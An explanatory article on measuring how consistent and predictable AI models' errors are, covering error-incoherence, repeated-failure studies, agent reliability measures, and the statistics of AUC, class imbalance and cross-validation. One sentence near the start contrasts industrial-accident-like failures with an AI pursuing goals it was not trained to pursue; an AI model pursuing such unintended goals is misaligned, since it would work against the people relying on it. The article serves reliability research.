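The results on model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Errors in the Gemma 3 family also became less consistent on the hardest MMLU questions as model size increased, but those in the Llama 3 family did not.

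Two other experiments gave more uniform results. In one, researchers trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so variance made up a rising share of the remaining error. The other was a survey in which one group ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent, but only 11 people did the ranking.

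Hägele and colleagues conclude in a blog post about the paper that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like an AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue.

### Objections and replies

Critics first objected that the ratio ignores how often a model errs. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its squared bias is 0.000001, its error-incoherence is 0.999, although it hardly ever errs. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program, but replied that the measure describes what a model's errors are like, not how often they occur. He thought a high ratio would still be good news for the nearly perfect model, since any goal it wrongly pursued would at least differ between runs.

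The reply is a fair defence of the definition, but the ratio should be reported with the error rate. Variation can also be desirable. A good poker player has to vary their play, and the decomposition would count that variation as error if one move were marked as correct.

Another objection is that longer answers to the same question may vary more because of the question rather than the model. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for several, so longer answers would vary more whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out, because the long ones can still support more options. The correlation still holds, but the objection weakens the inference that it reflects a property of the models. The predictability ceiling is unaffected, because it depends only on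 how much the answers vary, whatever the cause.

Critics also thought that the paper's summary overstated the link with model size, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the evidence doesn't show error-incoherence reliably falling with size. The authors revised the blog post, which now calls the relationship "inconsistent" and describes the result on long tasks as their most robust. They also specify that error-incoherence covers only the share of error due to variance. The everyday sense of incoherence is much broader and might also include contradicting oneself within a single answer.

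### Studies in which most errors repeat

Other researchers have asked models the same questions several times and found that most failures recur. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave six models images of a spiral with eight coloured dots along it and asked them to follow the line and list the colours in order. People managed this on 98.6% of the images with the most tightly wound spirals. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% on the loosest spirals to 20.3% on the tightest. It often failed by jumping to the neighbouring turn of the line and continuing from there.

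Hong and colleagues ran each model three times on the same 300 images, 100 at each of three densities. The table gives the average kappa between runs and how often two runs that both failed on an image produced the same wrong sequence. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows what kappa would be if only density affected how hard an image was.

| Model | Kappa | Same wrong sequence | Kappa from density alone |
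|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 0.96 | 74.3% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 59.7% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 46.5% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 56.6% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.64 | 41.7% | 0.46 |

Given these kappas, the predictability ceiling is at least 0.82 for every model. Some of the agreement arises because tight spirals are harder than loose ones, but kappa is higher than the figure for density alone in every row. Particular images are therefore hard for particular models for reasons beyond density.

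The wrong sequences matched in 42% to 74% of joint failures. This is further evidence that fits well with the conclusion of Hong and colleagues that the failures are largely systematic. Two wrong answers picked uniformly at random from the 40,320 possible orders of eight colours would almost never match, although this comparison overstates how surprising the matches are, because a model that jumps to the next turn has only a handful of places to do it. Detectors that look for disagreement between runs also miss repeated errors like these.

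Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, reached a similar conclusion about mortgage applications. In their test, a model reads an applicant's bank statements and loan form and answers a loan officer's question, such as which deposits count as large. They prepared two sets of documents for each combination of question and desired answer. If a model failed on one set, how much more likely was it to fail on the other? They expressed the result as a risk ratio:

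$$\text{RR} = \frac{P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong})}{P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first right})}.$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the second version 76.0% of the time after failing the first and 7.1% of the time after passing it, a ratio of 10.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two results were independent. The other six models had ratios from 3.0 for Mistral Small to 6.8 for GPT-5.5. Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of the errors come from the models' false beliefs rather than from chance.

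The ratios support a weaker conclusion. The two versions contain different documents, so the test shows whether a model tends to fail the same kind of question, not how it would respond to the same prompt again. The ratio also does not show whether the two wrong answers had anything in common. Differences in difficulty between questions can produce high ratios even if the model has no fixed belief. A model with a 0.9 chance of failing each question in one half of a set and a 0.1 chance of failing each question in the other half has a risk ratio of 4.6, even though chance decides each result.

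The risk ratio also depends on how often a model fails, which makes models hard to compare. Subtracting the two percentages avoids much of this problem, and because each model failed both versions about equally often, the difference equals kappa. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most consistent of the seven models at 0.73, ahead of Gemini at 0.69, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the least consistent at 0.50. A model's result on one version alone would therefore predict its result on the other with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.87, so there is a lot of regularity that a correctness predictor could use.

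### Separating noise from lasting inconsistency

Answers can change because a model is unstable, or stay the same and still conflict with one another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, devised a way to measure the two separately. The experiment concerned probability judgements. In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. One question asks for the probability that the plant will close. Separate questions ask how likely it is that one of the sources, a gazette, is careful, and how likely closure would be if the gazette were careful or careless. The answers should fit together. With the correct values,

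$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307,$$

so the direct answer should also be 0.307. The residual is the gap between a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers, measured in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

Potash gave each model some of the items in three wordings. If the residual scatters around zero as the wording changes, the model is unstable but has no lasting inconsistency. If it stays on one side of zero, the judgements conflict. To estimate the size of the lasting part, Potash averaged the residual over the three wordings, squared it, and averaged the squares over all items. Since the average of three noisy numbers is still noisy, the calculation also subtracts a third of the noise variance. Without that step, the estimate would count some instability as inconsistency, just as luck inflates an estimated predictability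 ceiling.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, and nearly the same noise. But the lasting part, which repeats between runs, was 0.28 for Gemini, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.40, and only 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that reached zero. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's. Potash detected a lasting part in four of the seven models, though it was small in GPT-6.1 Sol, and detected none in Claude Opus 5.5. The lasting part mostly varied from item to item, so a single correction applied to all of a model's answers would not remove it.

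These residuals measure disagreement between a model's own answers, so a model could have small residuals and still be wrong. Within every model, though, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

Potash also found no effect of reasoning length. The two most consistent models used the fewest reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model produces while thinking), and when one wording of an item led to longer reasoning than another, the residual was neither reliably larger nor smaller. This does not contradict the finding of Hägele and colleagues, because they measured how much answers scatter, while Potash measured how far related answers disagree. Potash also had one answer per wording and only 83 cases for the comparison.

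### Consistency and predictability as separate measurements

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) have proposed reporting the two properties side by side. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, defines twelve measures of how reliably an AI agent works, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

To measure consistency, they run each task several times and record the success rate $\hat p$. The task's score is

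$$1 - 4\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p),$$

and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Predictability has its own measures, including the AUC of the agent's stated confidence.

With enough runs, the four models at 50% accuracy have consistency scores of 0, 0.04, 0.64 and 1, the same as their kappa values. At other accuracies the two measures can differ. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly also scores 0.64 for consistency, but its kappa is 0 and its predictability ceiling is 0.50. The model with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same consistency score but a ceiling of 0.90. High consistency therefore does not guarantee that anyone could predict which tasks a model will fail.

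An agent's errors can be perfectly repeatable without its confidence reflecting them. An agent might fail the same tasks on every run and be equally confident about every task, including those it completes. Its consistency would be 1 and the AUC of its confidence would be 0.5, but a predictor given the results of an earlier run could forecast every failure. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and they identify consistency and predictability as the areas that most need research.

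### Why the findings are compatible

The success-or-failure version of error-incoherence is the share of errors that would become successes in a new run, and it allows some of these results to be compared. Calculated from the accuracies and kappas that Hong and colleagues report, that share ranges from 1% to 27%, depending on the model. In MortarBench, between 14% and 39% of failures on one set of documents were paired with a success on the other, so most errors persisted in both studies.

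Hägele and colleagues mainly report a trend, and variance's share of error can rise whether it starts low or high. They also gave models more ways to vary, because their prompts contained different worked examples and their multiple-choice measure counts switches from one wrong option to another. For example, if a model never picks the right option and chooses evenly among three wrong ones, variance makes up a third of its error in the squared-difference version of the measure. Its correctness is still completely predictable, because every answer is wrong.

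The tasks also differ, and errors need not vary between runs by the same amount on every kind of task, or even on every question in the same test. A model may misread a spiral because of something in the image, which is the same in every run. In a long chain of reasoning, a small random choice near the start can change everything that follows.

The predictability ceiling depends as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of model. In the earlier example, the model gets half its date questions wrong and every other question right, and a fifth of the questions involve dates. A new run would correct half its errors, so half its error is variance. The ceiling over the whole test is still 0.94, so an AUC of 0.52 there would mean that the predictor had missed an obvious pattern. On the date questions alone, every question has the same chance of error, so the ceiling is 0.50 and no predictor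 working from the questions could be expected to do better than chance.

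## When errors are rare: class imbalance and uncertainty

A set of questions can have a high predictability ceiling and still produce too few errors for anyone to find the pattern. In the 200-question example, the model got 180 answers right and 20 wrong, a class imbalance of nine to one. Such imbalance inflates some scores. It does not change the AUC expected by chance, but it makes any single AUC much less certain.

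### What each measure reports

A predictor that always forecasts "correct" is 90% accurate here but finds no errors. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, note that an error rate of 1% is unimpressive when 99% of cases belong to one class. They cite a review of classification studies in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers that the predictor labels as correct and the share of errors that it labels as errors. For the constant predictor, these shares are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

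Suppose another predictor flags 40 answers as likely errors, and 14 of them are errors. It has found 70% of the errors, but its accuracy is only 84% because it also flagged 26 correct answers. The constant predictor would therefore look better on accuracy alone.

Average precision suits a search for errors. To calculate it, we rank the answers from most to least suspicious. At each error, we take the share of answers down to that point that are errors, then average those shares. In the six-answer example from the earlier AUC calculation, the errors rank first and fourth, so the average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75. If the search is for correct answers instead, the same scores give an average precision of 0.89, while the AUC is 0.75 in both cases.

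| Measure | Always "correct" | Flags 40, finds 14 errors | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% | How often is the forecast right at this base rate? |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% | Does the yes/no forecast separate errors from correct answers? |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.78 | Do errors tend to rank below correct answers? |
| Average precision (for errors) | 0.10 | 0.28 | If someone checks the most suspicious answers first, how many will be errors? |

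The F-measure, another common score, combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated marking, uses Cohen's kappa to compare models' marks with human ones because imbalance would inflate plain accuracy.

### Why the chance levels differ

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, this probability is 0.5, however many errors and correct answers there are. But average precision depends on how common errors are.

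A theorem by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, puts the two side by side. Let $t$ be the suspicion score of a randomly chosen error. Let $F(t)$ be the share of correct answers with a higher suspicion score, $G(t)$ the share of all answers with a higher one, and $\varepsilon$ the share of answers that are errors. Then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[F(t)\right], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{G(t)}\right],$$

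where AP is the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision estimates. For a predictor without skill, correct answers exceed any threshold as often as answers in general do, so $F/G$ is 1 and AP equals $\varepsilon$. Meanwhile $F(t)$ averages one half, which gives an AUC of 0.5. In the example the chance level of average precision is therefore 0.10, although in a list of only 200 answers random rankings average slightly more, about 0.12.

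So an average precision of 0.28 is well above chance when a tenth of answers are errors, but far below chance when half are. The AUC can also be high when the average precision is low. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives a simulated example with a rare class in which the AUC was 0.95 and the average precision was 0.32.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between average precision and the AUC should depend on the purpose. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that average precision is simply the better measure when classes are imbalanced, 167 of them without a citation. Suppose an error and a correct answer are next to each other in the list but in the wrong order. Swapping them raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, 1/3,600 in the example, but raises average precision more near the suspicious end.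 Average precision therefore suits a reviewer who can check only a few answers and wants few false alarms, while the AUC suits someone asking whether the errors are predictable at all, with no particular use in mind.

### How uncertain an AUC is

Scores vary by luck, and the standard error measures how much. For a predictor without skill, the variance of the AUC is

$$\text{Var}_0 = \frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0},$$

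where $n_1$ is the number of correct answers and $n_0$ the number of errors. The standard error is its square root. With 180 and 20 it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{201}{12 \times 180 \times 20}} = 0.068.$$

Each error has some share of the correct answers ranked above it, and the AUC is the average of those shares. If the predictor has no skill and there are many correct answers, each share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its variance is 1/12. Averaging over 20 errors divides that variance by 20. An unlimited supply of correct answers would therefore lower the standard error only from 0.068 to 0.065, because precision is limited by the size of the rarer class, here the errors.

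The table shows sets of 200 answers with different numbers of errors. The last column gives the true AUC that a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting. The true AUC is the one the predictor would have on unlimited questions.

| Errors | Standard error | Middle 95% of chance scores | True AUC needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.047 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.37–0.63 | 0.69 |
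| 10 | 0.094 | 0.32–0.68 | 0.76 |

A predictor without skill would score 0.52 or more about 38% of the time with 20 errors, so the score in the example is unremarkable. But much better predictors could also have produced it. Away from 0.5 the variance depends on the AUC itself, written $A$, and Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, give Hanley and McNeil's approximation:

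$$\text{Var}(A) = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_0-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_1-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Here $Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random errors both look more suspicious than one random correct answer, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random error looks more suspicious than two random correct answers. At $A = 0.5$ both are one third and the formula reduces to the simpler one. At 0.52 it gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.65.

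The figure of 0.69 in the table comes from two steps. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a score at least 1.96 standard errors above 0.5, which is 0.634. For the score to clear that line 80% of the time, the true AUC has to be a further 0.84 standard errors higher:

$$0.5 + 1.96 \times 0.068 + 0.84 \times 0.068 \approx 0.69.$$

A predictor with a true AUC of 0.60 would pass the test only about three times in ten, so a failure would be weak evidence that the errors are unpredictable. To support that claim, a researcher would need something like an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an AUC large enough to matter.

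Medical researchers often calculate how wide a confidence interval will be before they collect or analyse data. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of lung failure, expected 41 patients in the smaller group and 152 in the larger. The researchers calculated an interval of about 0.66 to 0.84 for an AUC of 0.75 and judged it narrow enough. With 20 errors and 180 correct answers, the interval around the same AUC would be wider, about 0.62 to 0.88.

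### Assumptions, and what cross-validation adds

According to Dowding and Haufe, the simple variance formula assumes independent observations, scores that can be put in order, and equal variance in the two classes. They treat the resulting distribution as roughly normal once there are 20 observations in total. The formula also ignores ties, which reduce the variance.

The formula also assumes that one fixed predictor produced all the scores. In the example, cross-validation trained five predictors, each on data that included 16 errors. A different sample of questions would have produced better or worse predictors. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) separate these sources of uncertainty in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. Each observation affects the result when a predictor is scored on it and again when it helps to train the other predictors. Formulas for a fixed predictor count only the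 first effect. The random division into folds adds more variance.

Some of that variance arises because a fold-averaged AUC from ordinary cross-validation compares only answers in the same fold. Five folds of 36 correct answers and 4 errors provide 720 of the 3,600 possible pairs. If the scores are pure noise, leaving out the other pairs raises the standard error only from 0.068 to 0.069. With 20 folds, each containing a single error, it would be 0.071. Combining folds can also bias the AUC.

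Estimating the uncertainty from the spread of the five fold scores, as researchers sometimes do, usually gives too small a value because the folds share training data. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated classifiers with a true accuracy of 75% and 100 cases. Cross-validated accuracy was often about 10 percentage points too high or too low, compared with 7 points under a simple coin-tossing model. Error bars based on the spread across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of methods for predicting the effects of drug-like molecules, adapted the simulation to AUC and also found that the error bars were too narrow. A true AUC of 0.69 is therefore better treated as a minimum for the 200-question test than as a precise requirement.

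Chance can also make unpredictable errors look predictable, especially when researchers try several predictors and report the best. Møllersen and Holsbø (2026), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, calculate that someone guessing 20 coin tosses has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 people guess independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does this well. With 20 errors among 200 answers, the best of 20 independent predictors with no skill would have an AUC of about 0.63 on average. Real predictors trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions, so the best AUC would usually be less inflated.

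### Strong models run out of errors

As a model improves, the same test has less power to reveal a pattern in its errors. Suppose three models each answer 200 questions, and each has an error predictor with a true AUC of 0.69. The test would detect the predictor's skill about 98% of the time for a model with 50 errors, 80% for one with 20, and 53% for one with 10. The strongest model's errors would seem the most random, even though all three models' errors are equally predictable. In practice, the detection rates would probably differ even more, because the predictor for the strongest model also has the fewest errors to learn from.

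Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, an October 2026 study that gave several models 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and in English. They recorded the probability each model attached to its chosen answer and calculated the AUC, which measures how well that probability separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-6 Sol made one error in each language and GPT-6 Luna made four. The study reports an AUC only where there are at least five correct answers and five errors, so it lists the AUC for both models as "not estimable".

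The cut-off of five errors is conventional but sensible. With four errors among 172 answers, 95% of scores from a predictor with no skill would fall between about 0.21 and 0.79.

When a model makes very few errors, the AUC can be misleading because a single doubtful mark can determine it. With medium reasoning, GPT-6 Sol gave 170 of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and all of them were correct. Its only error was among the remaining two. The AUC would therefore be at least 170/171, or about 0.99, which looks like nearly perfect predictability. But that value would depend on one question from the 2011–2012 examination, about the best way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer is physical activity, while GPT-6 Sol and several other models chose bisphosphonates, a class of drug. Madrid-García and colleagues suggest that the official answer may no longer reflect current practice.

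The weaker models on the same examination made enough errors to measure. Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, made 12 errors in Spanish and had an AUC of 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96). Twelve errors can therefore be enough to detect a very strong signal, though not a modest one.

### More questions

Adding questions of the same kind changes the research question less than the other remedies do. At GPT-6 Luna's rate of four errors in 172 questions, collecting 20 errors would take 860 questions. For GPT-6 Sol it would take about 3,400, and writing that many reliable examination questions in one specialty may be impractical.

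Researchers often turn to a larger existing test instead. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical examination questions. Luna gave 137 wrong answers, and the AUC of its probabilities was 0.895, with a narrow interval of 0.869 to 0.918. Its accuracy was 89% on this test, compared with 98% on the rheumatology questions. At its rheumatology error rate, it would have made about 30 errors on 1,273 questions. Most of the extra errors therefore came from changing the examination rather than from adding questions, so this AUC does not measure how predictable Luna's rheumatology errors are.

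### Harder questions

Madrid-García and colleagues also tested the models on case descriptions, most of them published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. In 52 cases, the list of options included the correct diagnosis. GPT-6 Sol made 12 errors on these and GPT-6 Luna made 19, enough to estimate AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88, respectively.

These figures describe errors in diagnosing difficult cases and may not carry over to examination questions. Jev's AUC was above 0.90 on the examination in both languages but 0.74 on the cases, with a wide interval (0.60 to 0.86). Cases can also be so hard for a model that correct answers, rather than errors, become the rare class. Laya, a small model that performed near chance, got only 5 of the 52 cases right, and its AUC was 0.32, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.73.

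Choosing only hard questions can even remove the pattern a researcher is looking for. For the model that fails only on date questions, keeping only those questions would let a researcher collect errors five times as fast, but it would lower the predictability ceiling from 0.94 to 0.50.

### Repeated runs

Asking the same 200 questions five times gives 1,000 labels and perhaps 100 errors, but those errors are not independent. In both medical studies, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answers in all three runs. On the rheumatology questions, three runs turn its 4 errors into 12 without adding any information. Treating the 12 as independent would give a standard error of 0.084 instead of 0.146. Dowding and Haufe warn against the same mistake in experiments that measure each person many times, where applying a standard test to the pooled measurements gives wrong results.

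Repeated runs do help when answers vary. GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning changed its answer on 6 of the 52 difficult cases across three runs, so a single run doesn't fully show which cases are hard for it. Averaging over runs replaces each yes/no label with an estimated chance of success, so the researcher predicts which questions the model tends to fail rather than which it failed once. That may be the more useful target, but the number of different questions still limits what can be learned about it.

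### Class weights

Class weights adjust how a predictor is trained. In the example, the researcher could multiply the penalty for misclassifying each error by nine, so that the errors count for as much in total as the correct answers. This discourages the predictor from forecasting "correct" every time and can greatly improve its balanced accuracy.

It also changes what the predictor's probabilities mean. If the true chance of an error is $q$, an ideal predictor trained with these weights would output

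$$\frac{9q}{9q + (1-q)}.$$

A question with a 10% chance of error now gets a prediction of 50%. The output still rises with $q$, so the questions stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. If the predictor is too simple to represent the true chances, the weights can also change the order, which can raise or lower the AUC.

Weights do not add new errors to the data, so the predictor still learns from 16 errors in each round, and the researcher still has 20 to score it on. Discarding correct answers from the test until only 20 remain, to match the 20 errors, makes the chance level of accuracy a convenient 50%, but it raises the standard error of the AUC from 0.068 to 0.092.

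## How combining cross-validation folds can push a score below chance

In the 200-question example, each of the five folds has its own predictor, so the researcher has to combine five sets of scores into one AUC. Some common ways of combining them give useless features an AUC far below 0.5, and can make slightly informative features look useless.

### Pooling and averaging

A pooled AUC counts 3,600 pairs, and 2,880 of them (80%) compare scores from two different predictors. A fold-averaged AUC uses only the other 720.

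Comparisons between folds are fair only if the predictors use the same scale. Suppose that, in the first of two equal folds, the predictor gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every error, while the second fold's predictor gives 0.5 and 0.4. Each predictor ranks its own fold perfectly, so the fold-averaged AUC is 1. When the folds are pooled, errors from the first rank above correct answers from the second, and the AUC falls to 0.75.

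Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, trained a classifier to find the 2.5% of documents in a news collection that belonged to one category, using four stratified folds. The AUCs within the folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80%. Two of the four predictors gave scores on roughly the same scale, while the other two gave scores shifted well away from it.

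The F-measure is even more sensitive to the method of combination. In the same collection, Forman and Scholz looked for a rarer category, with 15 documents out of 1,504:

| Fold | Documents found | False alarms | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 5 | 50% |

The same predictions can score 69%, 73% or 58%, depending on how the folds are combined. Averaging the last column gives 69%. Another common method averages the share of flags that are right (60%) and the share of documents found (94%) over the folds, then combines the two averages, which gives 73%. Adding up the counts from all the folds first (14 documents found, 19 false alarms and 1 missed) gives 58%.

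Forman and Scholz ran simulations in which they knew the true F-measure, and only the method that adds up the counts across folds was almost unbiased. They therefore recommend calculating the F-measure from the total counts, but averaging the AUC across folds. They also found that WEKA, a widely used program, pooled the AUC in one of its interfaces and averaged it in another. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, ask researchers to report the class counts and the rule for combining folds, because "ten-fold cross-validation" alone does not identify the procedure.

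### A predictor that ignores its features

In many designs, differences in scale depend on the labels of the held-out answers, so they matter more than random differences would. The clearest case is leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every answer is its own fold. With 200 answers, the researcher trains 200 predictors, each on 199 answers, and uses each to score the answer left out. A single answer has no AUC, so the researcher has to pool the scores.

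Take a predictor that ignores its features and outputs the share of correct answers in its training data. With $N$ questions, a base rate of $\pi$ and a held-out label $y_i$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error), that share is

$$\frac{N\pi - y_i}{N-1}.$$

Holding out a correct answer leaves 179 correct answers among the other 199, so the output is 179/199, or 0.8995. Holding out an error leaves all 180 correct answers, so the output is 180/199, or 0.9045. Every error therefore gets a higher output than every correct answer, and the pooled AUC is 0, although it should be 0.5 because the predictor uses no information about the individual questions.

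The two outputs differ by only half a percentage point, but the AUC depends only on their order. A measure that uses the size of the forecasts is barely affected. The average squared error here is 0.0909, compared with 0.0900 for a predictor that always outputs 0.9.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this effect distributional bias. Holding out a label always shifts the training average away from that label, so the average reveals it. A predictor that outputs the negative of the training average therefore gets an AUC of 1 on any dataset. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, give another useless formula that scores 1. A pooled leave-one-out AUC can thus be too high or too low, though ordinary predictors usually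 follow the training average and score too low.

Class weights can also reduce accuracy to 0%. If each error counts nine times, the featureless predictor's estimated probability that an answer is correct is 179/359, or 0.499, for a held-out correct answer and 180/351, or 0.513, for a held-out error. The AUC is still 0, and with the usual threshold of 0.5, the predictor now labels every correct answer as an error and every error as correct.

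### Larger folds and exact stratification

The effect is weaker when folds are larger. Suppose the researcher divides the 200 questions at random into ten folds of 20. A fold with four errors leaves 164 correct answers among the 180 in the training data, a share of 0.911, while a fold with no errors leaves 160, a share of 0.889. Answers in folds with more errors therefore get higher scores, so errors again tend to score higher than correct answers. The table gives the featureless predictor's pooled AUC for several ways of dividing the questions.

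| Division of the 200 questions | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|
| 200 folds of one question | 0 |
| Ten random folds of 20 | 0.31 on average |
| Five random folds of 40 | 0.38 on average |
| Ten folds, each with 18 correct answers and 2 errors | 0.50 |
| Five folds, each with 36 correct answers and 4 errors | 0.50 |

If every fold has 18 correct answers and 2 errors, every training set has 162 correct answers and 18 errors, so the predictor always outputs 0.9. All pairs are then tied, and the AUC is 0.5.

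Stratification has to be exact for this to work. If the model had made 25 errors instead of 20, the most even division into ten folds would put three errors in each of five folds and two in each of the others. The featureless predictor would then score 0.44.

Keeping related items together can also make it impossible to divide errors evenly among folds. Suppose the 200 answers come from 40 questions, each asked in five wordings, and the model gets four of the questions wrong in every wording. If all five wordings of a question must stay in the same fold, the most even division into five folds puts one failed question in each of four folds and none in the fifth. All 40 answers in the fifth fold are correct, but they get the lowest scores, so the pooled AUC is 0.39. Calculated separately for each fold before averaging, the AUC would be 0.5 in the four folds with errors and undefined in the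 fifth.

### Trained predictors on random data

Real predictors do use their features, so the size of the effect depends on how much the features influence the scores. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, explain this with Bayes' theorem. (Microarrays measure the activity of many genes at once.) The log-odds that an answer with features $x$ is correct are

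$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{error}\mid x)} = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_0$ describe how common those features are among correct answers and among errors, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of correct answers and errors in the training data. Only the first term on the right depends on the features. If they carry little information, that term is close to zero for every answer, and the class shares determine how answers from different folds rank against each other.

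Parker and colleagues simulated 30 cases with features unrelated to the labels. With ten random folds, the pooled AUC could fall below 0.3. It was below the chance level of 0.5 at every class balance, and lowest when one class was rare. The fold-averaged AUC stayed at 0.5. Class imbalance doesn't affect the AUC of a single predictor, but it can affect the pooled AUC when the class balance of the training data varies between predictors. This surprised people who thought the AUC was immune to class imbalance.

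Austin and colleagues measured the effect on several standard methods, using random labels and 20 random features. Under leave-one-out, the average AUC was 0.23 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and 0.48 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. A method that copies the labels of the five most similar cases also averaged 0.48. Logistic regression scored lowest because its predictions stayed closest to the training average.

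The logistic regression was regularised, meaning that training penalised large feature weights. Regularisation helps when data are scarce, but it also makes the ranking depend more on the class shares. The AUC was always 0 at the strongest settings and averaged 0.48 at the weakest.

Class imbalance increased the bias. To isolate the bias, Austin and colleagues used the predictor that outputs the negative of the training average. Its AUC rises above 0.5 by as much as the ordinary version's falls below. When they left out four cases at a time, the AUC averaged 0.76 with equal classes and 0.88 when one class made up 10% of the data. When they left out 100 cases at a time, it averaged 0.55 across all class balances. Errors are 10% of the answers in the 200-question example, so it has the kind of imbalance that makes the bias large.

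Fold scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the class shares, since each predictor learned from slightly different data. Parker and colleagues note that such random differences pull the pooled AUC towards 0.5, not 0. This reduction is often small when the signal is weak. For example, if the AUC is 0.60 within each of five folds, and the folds' scores are shifted by random amounts as large as the spread of scores within a fold, the pooled AUC is about 0.58.

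### How a weak signal can disappear

A researcher who sees a score far below 0.5 can at least tell that something is wrong. The bias is more dangerous to a study of model errors when it lowers the score for a weak but real signal to about 0.5, because that score looks like evidence that the errors have no pattern.

The log-odds formula shows how strong a signal this can hide. Under leave-one-out in the example, the class-share term is log(179/20), or 2.19, when the held-out answer is correct and log(180/19), or 2.25, when it is an error. This term therefore raises the error's score by 0.057 relative to the correct answer's in every pair. Suppose the predictor combines its features perfectly and the resulting evidence has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread for correct answers and errors. Then a predictor with a true AUC of 0.57 gets a pooled AUC of 0.50 on average. A true AUC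 of 0.60 becomes 0.56, and 0.70 becomes 0.68.

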